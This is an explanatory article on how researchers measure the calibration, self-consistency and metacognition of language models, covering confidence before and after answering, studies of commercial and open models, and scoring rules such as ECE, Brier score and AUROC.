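# Calibration and self-consistency as measures of honesty and metacognition in language models

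## What calibration, self-consistency, metacognition and honesty mean for a language model

Calibration and self-consistency are two properties of the confidence that a language model attaches to its answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Self-consistency is how well a model agrees with itself, for instance whether it reports the same confidence before answering a question and after rereading its answer. Researchers use both to study metacognition, the ability to judge and steer one's own thinking, and honesty, in the sense of accurately reporting what one knows and does not know.

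Someone who asks a model about a drug dose or a point of law needs to know which answers to check. The tone of the answer is little help, because models almost always sound confident, even when they are wrong (Li, Yang and colleagues, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, 2024).

### Where a model's confidence can be found

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. If a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns a probability of 70% to "Canberra" and 25% to "Sydney", it will answer Sydney about one time in four. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw.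 At temperature 1 they are unchanged, and lower temperatures increasingly favour the most likely tokens, until the answers hardly vary.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, because no single quantity in this process defines it. The simplest measure is verbal confidence, where the model writes something like "I am 80% sure". Another is the token probabilities, such as the 70% on "Canberra" in the example. A third uses the activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the answer will be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts these methods by the access they require. Anyone can read the model's words, but token probabilities are available only where the provider exposes them, and a probe needs access to the activations.

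A model's verbal confidence, such as "80%", is text that the model generates in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches the model's underlying probabilities. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, object that studies often treat stated confidence, probes and the agreement of repeated answers as interchangeable measures of one inner state. These signals are better thought of as different measures, which may or may not agree.

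### Calibration and self-monitoring

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain, and if her forecasts at other percentages are equally accurate. One dry day after an 80% forecast cannot show whether she was wrong, so calibration has to be measured over many forecasts. The same standard applies to language models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ask that a model be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A model is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than its actual accuracy.

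Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the long run, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ghosh and colleagues compare this forecaster to language models whose stated confidence stays close to their average accuracy whatever the question.

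That forecaster lacks the ability to tell one day from another. For a model, the corresponding ability is self-monitoring, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. A student shows this ability when she marks the exam answers she guessed. If most of the marked answers are wrong and most of the unmarked ones are right, her self-monitoring is good, even though she gave no numerical confidence. She may still be badly overconfident, expecting 95% on the exam and getting 60%. Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, treat it and calibration as the two key facets of how confidence relates to accuracy. Each has its own measures, and the usual one for self-monitoring is AUROC, the probability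 that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Three kinds of self-consistency

Checking calibration or self-monitoring requires knowing the right answers, but checking self-consistency does not, because it compares a model only with itself. This makes self-consistency easier to measure but limits what it can prove. The term refers to three different comparisons, and papers do not always specify which one they use.

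Confidence revision is the change in a model's stated confidence from before it answers to after it reviews its finished answer. A model whose stated confidence falls from 90% to 50% has revised by 40 percentage points. The two figures can't both be good estimates of the same thing unless the review revealed new information.

Answer agreement is the share of independently sampled answers to one question that have the same meaning. In much of the literature, "self-consistency" means only this, or a technique that samples many answers and keeps the most common one. The reasoning, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, is that a confident model should give stable answers when the question is repeated. Steyvers and Peters point to a similar theory of human confidence, in which a feeling of certainty arises from the consistency of the candidate answers that come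 to mind. Agreement is different from correctness, however. A model that has thoroughly learned the mistake about Sydney will repeat it ten times out of ten. If a model is asked to name any city in France, ten samples may give ten different answers, all of them right.

The remaining kind is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choices. For example, a quiz might add one point for a right answer, deduct one for a wrong answer, and give zero for a pass. If a model claims 90% confidence in its answer and then passes, its choice is inconsistent with its stated confidence. An observer can detect this without knowing the right answer.

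### Metacognition: monitoring and control

The vocabulary comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed a framework that writers on language models still use. They divide a thinking system into an object-level, where remembering and reasoning happen, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information about the object-level's state to the meta-level. Control is the flow of information in the other direction, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare this to using a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control.

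A student preparing for an exam, an example also used by Koriat (2007) in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, monitors her learning when she notices that she has not really taken in the chapter on inflation, and controls it when she therefore gives the chapter another hour. Monitoring can exist without control, which Nelson and Narens illustrate with a time traveller who may watch history but not change it. A language model monitors when it states a confidence figure. It exercises control when it looks something up or abstains, which means declining to answer or saying that the question has no known answer. A model that says "20% sure" and then presents its answer as settled fact is doing something like monitoring without control.

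Nelson and Narens also separate prospective judgements, about a response still to come, from retrospective ones, about a response already given. A model's confidence before answering is prospective, and its confidence after reviewing its answer is retrospective. In people, three kinds of prospective judgement do not correlate highly with each other: how easy an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall. Some disagreement between a model's various reports on itself should therefore not be very surprising.

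Perhaps the most useful feature of Nelson and Narens's framework is that it treats people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, rather than as a true picture of the mind. A specialist in optics examines a telescope in the same way, to find where its image is faithful and where it is distorted. The distortions in self-reports can be large. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to keep studying each item until they were certain they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. This approach also suits language models well, because a researcher can compare a model's reports with its performance without first deciding whether the model has an inner life for the reports to describe.

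Researchers disagree about whether "metacognition" is the right word for anything language models do. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition and note that many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model criticises and revises its own output. They also report the view that the apparent metacognition is a by-product of imitating patterns in human text. Steyvers and Peters add that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate, second assessment of one's first judgement, and that a language model may not make such an assessment unless a prompt calls for it. Scores for calibration and self-monitoring measure how well a model's reports track its performance, but not how the model produces those reports, so they do not settle the dispute.

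### Two senses of honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an honest AI system as one that asserts only what it believes. It distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which requires that the statement be true. A model that learned a wrong birth date from its training data and repeats it is honest but untruthful.

It is hard to say what "believes" means for a language model. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because it avoids this question. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead offers a working definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Researchers can then pressure the model to deceive and check whether it contradicts that belief. The definition requires self-consistency,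 so if the neutral answers disagree, the model has no recorded belief and cannot be counted as lying.

The other common sense of honesty concerns the limits of a model's knowledge. Askell and colleagues want a model to be calibrated and honest about its own capabilities and levels of knowledge, and they warn that imitating a humble expert's replies is not enough. If a model opens every answer with "I could be mistaken", the user cannot tell which answers are doubtful. Li and colleagues divide this sense of honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognising what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying it faithfully. A model can fail at the first by having no usable signal that its answer is a guess, or at the second by having that signal and still writing as if the answer were certain.

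Some definitions combine the two senses of honesty. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) call a model honest if it accurately reports its beliefs and its confidence in them. But the distinction matters when measuring confidence, because an overconfident model need not be lying. A model that gives 95% confidence for an answer that is right half the time fails to report accurately what it knows. It is lying only if it had a lower figure available and gave the higher one to mislead.

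### How Kadavath and colleagues joined the ideas

Researchers had studied the calibration of machine-learning systems for years before anyone connected it closely with honesty. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the connection explicit in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They used "honesty" as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas: truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability (revealing one's reasoning fully and faithfully) and non-deceptiveness. They started with calibration because a model can also be asked about its own knowledge, such as whether it could answer a given trivia question. If its answers to such questions are calibrated, they argued, it must have some grasp of where its knowledge ends.

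They worked mainly with pretrained models, which have learned to continue human text but have not been further trained as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave its answers matched well with how often those answers were correct. The lettered options mattered because a model that must write out its answer divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing it, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single phrasing's probability reflects its full confidence.

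For open questions they therefore used a method called P(True). The model first samples an answer. A new prompt then shows it the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true", taken from its token probabilities rather than from a percentage it writes. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, most scores were near 50% and calibration was poor. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

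They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The estimate responded sensibly to context. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. It was often poorly calibrated on kinds of task that the training had not covered.

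Kadavath and colleagues raised the objection that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for anybody and carry no information about this model in particular. To test this, they took two models with different pretraining data and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher P(IK) to the questions that it alone could answer, but only by about six percentage points on average, which is limited evidence of self-knowledge.

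Their results had other limits that justify the "mostly" in their title. They also tested a model further trained on human preferences, the kind of training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Its calibration looked very poor, although a single temperature adjustment largely fixed it. They did not address models that might learn to deceive.

Results since then have been more mixed. Steyvers and Peters cite some studies which conclude that language models lack essential metacognitive abilities, and others in which models distinguish quite well between problems they can and cannot solve. They attribute part of the conflict to method, because some researchers ask models to state their confidence and others compute it from token probabilities. Comparisons between methods also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites Tian and colleagues, who found that stated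 scores were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and Ni and colleagues, who found that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Liu and colleagues also report mixed findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. They describe overconfidence as well documented but not universal, since models were underconfident on one of the tasks they cite.

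## Asking for confidence before the answer and after a review

The confidence a model states also depends on when someone asks for it. If researchers ask both before the model answers and after it has reviewed its answer, they can compare the two figures with each other and with whether the answer was correct.

### The procedure step by step

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) uses three prompts and a grading step. The researcher first shows the model only a question and asks it to estimate, without attempting a solution, its chance of solving it correctly, from 0 to 100%. In a fresh prompt, the researcher then asks the model to solve the question step by step. This prompt doesn't mention confidence, so that the model answers much as it would for an ordinary user. In the third prompt, the researcher shows the model the question and its own answer and asks for the probability that the answer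 is correct, again without letting it solve the problem. Finally, the researcher grades the answer against a reference solution.

Each question therefore yields a confidence before answering, an answer, a grade and a confidence after review. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of naming the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney", and on review gives that answer a 60% chance of being right. The confidence revision is a fall of 30 percentage points. This is in the right direction, since the answer is wrong, but the model still rates it as more likely right than wrong. With several hundred such records, the researcher can calculate calibration and self-monitoring separately for confidence before answering and after review.

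A model can reasonably change its confidence on a single question after seeing its answer. Its first estimate has to account for every answer it might give, while its second judges only the one it gave. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" seven times in ten when asked for Australia's capital would be right to report 70% confidence beforehand, then raise or lower it after seeing which city it named. Over many questions, though, the two estimates should agree on average, because a model that can expect its confidence to fall after review should report lower confidence from the start.

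### What "before" can mean

"Before" can mean before the model answers, or after it answers but before anyone asks it to review the answer. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of rating scales, uses the second timing. Dai and Wang tell the model to answer the question and then give its confidence in the same reply.

Confidence given before answering is a forecast from the question alone, so it can reflect only things like how hard the question looks and how familiar its subject is. Confidence given with an answer is a first estimate of whether that answer is correct. If a model's confidence is 90% before answering and 60% after review, the change may come from producing the answer, from rereading it, or from both, and Kale's procedure cannot separate these causes. To isolate the effect of the review, a researcher would also need the model's confidence when it gave the answer.

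Psychologists have compared similar timings in people. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave volunteers 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then showed them a word and asked whether it was the solution. Some rated their confidence after deciding, some after seeing the word but before deciding, and some before seeing the word. Confidence tracked accuracy best in those who rated it after deciding. For them, each step up a four-point confidence scale went with an increase of 0.63 in the log-odds of being right, compared with 0.40 for those who rated it between seeing the word and deciding, and 0.29 for those who rated it before seeing the word. The difference between 0.63 and 0.40 was only just significant in a one-sided test, and 0.40 and 0.29 did not differ reliably.

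Models may not show the same pattern. When people answer a question, they may also get a sense of how easily the answer came to mind. *Metacognition about the past and future* presents the hypothesis that people rely on this fluency when they look back and on their recent successes when they look ahead. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* that chatbots can use cues in the question but almost certainly don't experience fluency. Even for people, it is unclear whether forecasts are inherently worse or are worse only because they rest on less information. Otomo and Kawachi (2026) set out to test this in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*.

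Siedlecka and colleagues worried that people who had seen the word might silently make up their minds before rating their confidence. A model may likewise start solving a problem it has been told not to solve. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems, then asked it whether it could solve each problem while showing it more and more of its own solution. Their score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". As the model saw more of its solution, the scores moved from the middle towards 0 or 1. So if a model reasons about a problem before rating its confidence, its "before" rating is already partly an "after" rating. The scores became more decisive, but the experiment doesn't show that they became more accurate, because Fu and colleagues compared them with the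 model's own final yes or no and not with whether the solution was right.

The names for these judgements can also mislead. Kale calls confidence before answering a "feeling of knowing" and confidence after review a "judgement of learning", both terms from memory research. As Siedlecka and colleagues explain them, a feeling of knowing is someone's judgement about whether they would later recognise an answer they cannot recall. Kale, like Fu and colleagues, uses the term more loosely, for any judgement about whether one can answer. A judgement of learning is a prediction that one will later recall something one has just studied. Kale instead measures confidence in an answer already given, which psychologists call retrospective confidence, so findings about judgements of learning do not automatically apply to it.

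### What changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Kale ran the procedure on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 750 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC, the measure of self-monitoring. A lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

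| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 ± 0.027 | 0.194 ± 0.021 | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 ± 0.041 | 0.315 ± 0.045 | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 ± 0.039 | 0.286 ± 0.041 | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 ± 0.023 | 0.077 ± 0.024 | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
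| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 ± 0.061 | 0.108 ± 0.064 | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 ± 0.051 | 0.472 ± 0.053 | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |

On trivia, the review barely changed calibration for either model. In mathematics, Claude's forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the problems it would get right (AUROC 0.500), but its AUROC rose to 0.791 after it saw its own solutions. On logic puzzles, the review reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.483 to 0.286, but it increased Claude's from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowered its AUROC. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can sometimes produce false certainty.

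Most of the other changes are small relative to their margins of error. Of the twelve before-and-after pairs in the table, only three have intervals that do not overlap: GPT-5.4's ECE in logic, Claude's AUROC in mathematics, and Claude's ECE in logic, which got worse. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, particularly when both figures come from the same questions, but they are a reason to be cautious about a gain of 0.03.

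Kale capped the models' output at 450 tokens, roughly 300 to 350 words, which may also have affected the mathematics and logic results. A longer solution would be cut off before its conclusion, so the grader would probably mark it wrong, and the model would then review an unfinished answer. The paper gives no count of such cases.

Longer tasks show a different pattern. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks as agents, meaning systems that work through many steps with tools. Separate agents, built on the same models, estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, and others also saw the finished patch. Estimates made without the patch had a higher AUROC for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53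 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is significant on its own, so the result is weak evidence that seeing the patch made the estimates worse. It is better evidence that seeing the patch did not bring the improvement one might expect.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through. Confidence usually fell as the GPT and Claude agents worked, but about as much on tasks they would complete as on tasks they would fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise finds that confidence early in a long task is of little use for predicting success, while confidence at the end is clearly informative. At the final step, confidence was on average 15 points higher than over the first 70% of the task in successful runs, and 6 points lower in failed ones.

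In a coarser version of the procedure, participants estimate their total score before a test and again after it. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of work by Cash and colleagues, reports that both people and chatbots tended to overestimate their scores beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. A person who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 after the test. Such totals can reveal overconfidence, but they cannot show whether a model was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

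### Hallucinated answers and local questions

To see which kinds of error the two confidence ratings might help detect, Kale had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers into knowledge gaps, reasoning failures and hallucinations (invented facts or misused theorems). Confidence was highest for hallucinations, averaging 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after, and lowest for reasoning failures. The size of the revision did not differ significantly between the three kinds of error (p = 0.366).

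The hallucinated answers had high confidence partly because of how the categories were defined. Kale defines a hallucination as the model *confidently* producing made-up facts, and counts an answer that hedged between alternatives as a knowledge gap, so the annotators were sorting answers partly by how sure they sounded. The finding that confidence stayed high after the review depends less on this definition.

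Kale also tested models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed calibration error by at most 0.051, but calibration was much worse on 201 questions about local events. Native speakers wrote these from Marathi news reports, and one was about where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022. When the models stated their confidence before answering, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.421 and Claude's was 0.378, compared with 0.195 and 0.071 on English trivia. Their AUROCs, 0.521 and 0.558, were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

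Here the review improved calibration more than it had on English trivia. ECE fell to 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude. But AUROC rose only to 0.579 and 0.616, so the models remained poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that trying to answer made them less confident in right and wrong answers alike. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than their subject, so the gap between the two sets can't be attributed to local knowledge alone. The grading also differed, since native speakers marked the local answers by hand and could give partial credit.

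### Open models and their activations

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, makes this comparison on nine datasets with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale concludes that confidence after answering is consistently better calibrated than confidence before answering, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper dates from July 2026, three months before the results above; 2027 is the year of the conference it was prepared for.

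The figures for the open models support this. Across five models and three kinds of task, AUROC rose in all fifteen cases, by 0.02 to 0.08. ECE fell in fourteen and stayed the same in one. Many of these gains are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why the results improved so consistently. The gains are still small. Qwen3-7B's AUROC in mathematics, for instance, rose from 0.51 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

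The claim is less well supported for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The July paper's figures for these two models, including the margins, match the October paper's after rounding, except for two logic results. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering is 0.38 in the July paper and 0.483 in the October paper, and Claude's ECE after answering is 0.27 in July and 0.472 in October. Claude's calibration in logic therefore improves with the July figure but gets markedly worse with the October one. Although the papers describe different prompts and datasets, the close agreement elsewhere suggests that they report the same measurements. If so, at least one figure in each conflicting pair is wrong.

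The October paper's Brier scores suggest that its figures are the more plausible ones. A Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and in every row of that paper it lies within 0.05 of the ECE. Claude's Brier score for logic after review is 0.456, which fits October's ECE of 0.472 far better than July's 0.27. The same check favours October's figure for GPT-5.4. Even the July table has exceptions to its "consistent" improvement, as Claude's AUROC in logic falls from 0.77 to 0.70. The October paper's claim that a review generally but not always helps is therefore safer.

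The July paper also compares verbal confidence with linear probes, which is possible only with open models. Kale trained the probes on the models' activations at the end of each confidence prompt, just before the model would write its figure. On questions the probes had not seen, their AUROC was higher than that of verbal confidence by 0.05 to 0.11 before answering and by 0.07 to 0.15 after. Their calibration error was lower by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logic questions, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in mathematics.

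The probes' calibration gains are somewhat inflated because the probes were trained on graded answers from the same datasets. They could learn how often the model is right on those datasets, which the model was not told. A probe could score well on ECE by giving that average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but this would not raise its AUROC. The AUROC gains are therefore better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's stated confidence. A probe may still have learned which kinds of question are hard, so its success does not prove that the model has an accurate sense of its own certainty and fails to express it.

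Some of what a model's answer reveals can be predicted from the question. Kale trained another predictor that uses the activations before the answer to estimate what the probe's output would be after it. On factual questions, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for the probe before answering and 0.756 for the probe after. It did not transfer reliably between kinds of task. Where it works, it saves money if the user doesn't need the answer, because getting a confidence figure after an answer costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as getting one from the question alone.

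### How wording, scale and context change the figures

A before-and-after comparison is useful only if the difference comes from the answer rather than from the wording of the request. Small changes in wording seem to have little effect on how questions rank by confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions and reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidence given in response to two similarly worded requests. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.986 for robustness when the researchers reworded the prompt for the answer and 0.913 when they reworded the prompt for the confidence. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones.

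Changing a prompt's wording can shift confidence estimates without changing their ranking. If a new wording took 20 points off every estimate, the old and new estimates would still correlate perfectly, but the calibration would be very different. Something close to this happened when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, instead of using the standard prompt, which had them judge whether the patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed. Its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30 because it had been far too confident, but it was no better at spotting the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, which looks more like real detection, though the difference was not statistically significant.

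The role a prompt assigns can also affect confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, models told to answer as an expert, a layman or a person of a particular race, gender or age changed their confidence to fit the stereotype, while their accuracy stayed the same. Kale's October study worded its two requests slightly differently, using the likelihood of "solving" a problem in one and the probability that an answer is "correct" in the other. This difference could explain part of a small revision, but is unlikely to explain a change that helps one model and harms another.

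The rating scale is a larger problem. Dai and Wang found that models use very little of the range from 0 to 100. In each of six models, the three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of all replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often. Models kept to round numbers even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73, and on a scale from 3 to 38, the smallest Qwen model gave figures well outside the range in 21% of its replies.

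A model that mostly reports its confidence as 90, 95 or 100 may have no usual way to express a small loss of it. An unchanged figure after a review is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgement is unchanged. A drop from 95 to 90 may also be a switch between stock figures rather than a measured loss of five points.

Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which relates the information in a model's confidence to its performance on the task and is ideally 1. All seven models scored higher when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100, by 0.03 to 0.08. On a scale from 60 to 100, efficiency fell sharply, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because the models' ratings still clustered near the top. The scoring may exaggerate this drop. Dai and Wang convert every rating to a range from 0 to 1 and, in one version of the analysis, count only those above 0.9 as high confidence.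 A rating of 95 converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asks models for a yes or no instead of a number before they attempt a problem, partly because models from different providers use graded scales differently. This makes models easier to compare, but a "yes" doesn't show whether a model is 60% or 99% sure.

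Finally, the researcher has to decide what to include in the model's context when asking for the second confidence estimate. If both estimates come from the same conversation, the model may repeat the first or adjust it only slightly. A low first estimate, such as 30%, may also make its answer more cautious. Fresh prompts prevent both effects, but then the model can assess only what the researcher includes. Kale includes the reasoning along with the answer, which gives the model more to check than the answer alone. In the July study, however, the open models could use up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem, but the confidence prompt was limited to 1,024, so the models may have reviewed their longest solutions with part of the text missing.

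## How the scores separate calibration error from inconsistency

A researcher can score Kale's before-and-after records by comparing either confidence figure with the grade or by comparing the two figures with each other.

### Scores that compare confidence with the truth

Li and colleagues express perfect calibration as a formula:

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

In words, of all the answers to which a model gives confidence p, a share p is right. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

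ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers that fall in bin k, pₖ is their average confidence, qₖ is the share of them that are right, and Σₖ sums over the bins. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 75% of those right, and it gives 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets half of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence figures are uninformative. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE.

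The Brier score uses single answers and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean of (cᵢ − yᵢ)² over N answers, where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 90%.

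Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in a few lines. Take a bin in which every answer has confidence p and a share q is right. The right answers each contribute (1 − p)² and the wrong ones p², so the average in the bin is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the squared calibration gap. The term q(1 − q) measures how mixed the bin is: it is 0 if the answers are all right or all wrong, and largest when half are right. Averaged over the bins, this mixture equals the mixture in the whole set of answers minus the amount that sorting by confidence removes. With ȳ for overall accuracy, this gives

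Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution increases as accuracy varies more between bins, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. The split is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), similar splits exist for every score that favours stating the probability one believes, as the Brier score does.

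The split explains why a better Brier score need not mean better calibration. The improvement may come from higher resolution instead, as *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) points out. The split also gives a minimum standard. A forecaster who always gives the average accuracy has no reliability error and no resolution, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if it scores better than this, which requires resolution to exceed reliability error.

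AUROC, the measure of self-monitoring, comes from comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) ÷ (all pairs)

With 10 right and 10 wrong answers, there are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 70 pairs and 10 are ties, which count as half, AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving every figure would leave it unchanged, though ECE might change greatly.

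### Scores that compare a model with itself

Confidence revision has two simple summaries:

Mean signed revision = (1/N) Σᵢ (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ)

Mean absolute revision = (1/N) Σᵢ |afterᵢ − beforeᵢ|

The mean signed revision, or drift, shows whether confidence rises or falls overall, while the mean absolute revision is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. If a model raises its confidence by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the rest, its drift is 0 and its mean absolute revision is 20 points.

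Neither formula includes the grade, but drift still limits how well calibrated a model can be. The model's confidence before answering and after review applies to the same answers, so both averages should match the same accuracy. If confidence averages 90% before answering and 60% after review, at most one average can match the accuracy. If accuracy is 60%, the first average is 30 points too high. At any other accuracy, the two errors still add up to at least 30 points. The ECE before and the ECE after must therefore sum to at least the size of the drift, here 0.30.

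The limit doesn't apply in reverse, since a model with no drift can have any calibration error. Drift also can't show which of the two averages is wrong. It equals the change in overconfidence, so a drift of −10 points makes a model that was overconfident by 20 points better calibrated and one that was underconfident worse calibrated.

### Why a revision is not in itself a fault

A model's confidence before answering and its confidence after answering need to agree only on average over many questions, because producing an answer gives the model new information. Requiring the two to agree on every question would penalise the model for using that information.

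*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives this standard for an ideal forecaster from a basic rule of probability. Before the review, the chance that an answer is right equals the average of the chances after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. The model that names Canberra seven times in ten, for example, might raise its confidence from 70% to 85% when it sees that it answered Canberra and lower it to 35% when it sees that it answered Sydney. It revises every time, but its figures are consistent because the revised ones average to the original 70% (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35 = 70).

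In symbols, the condition is

E[after | before = p] = p, for every p

where E means the average to be expected. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The condition forbids predictable drift, and it has to hold at every level of confidence. Suppose a model lowers all its 90% figures to 70% and raises an equal number of 50% figures to 70%. Its overall drift is 0, but anyone who knows its first figure can predict which way it will move. The model could have made the same correction before it answered.

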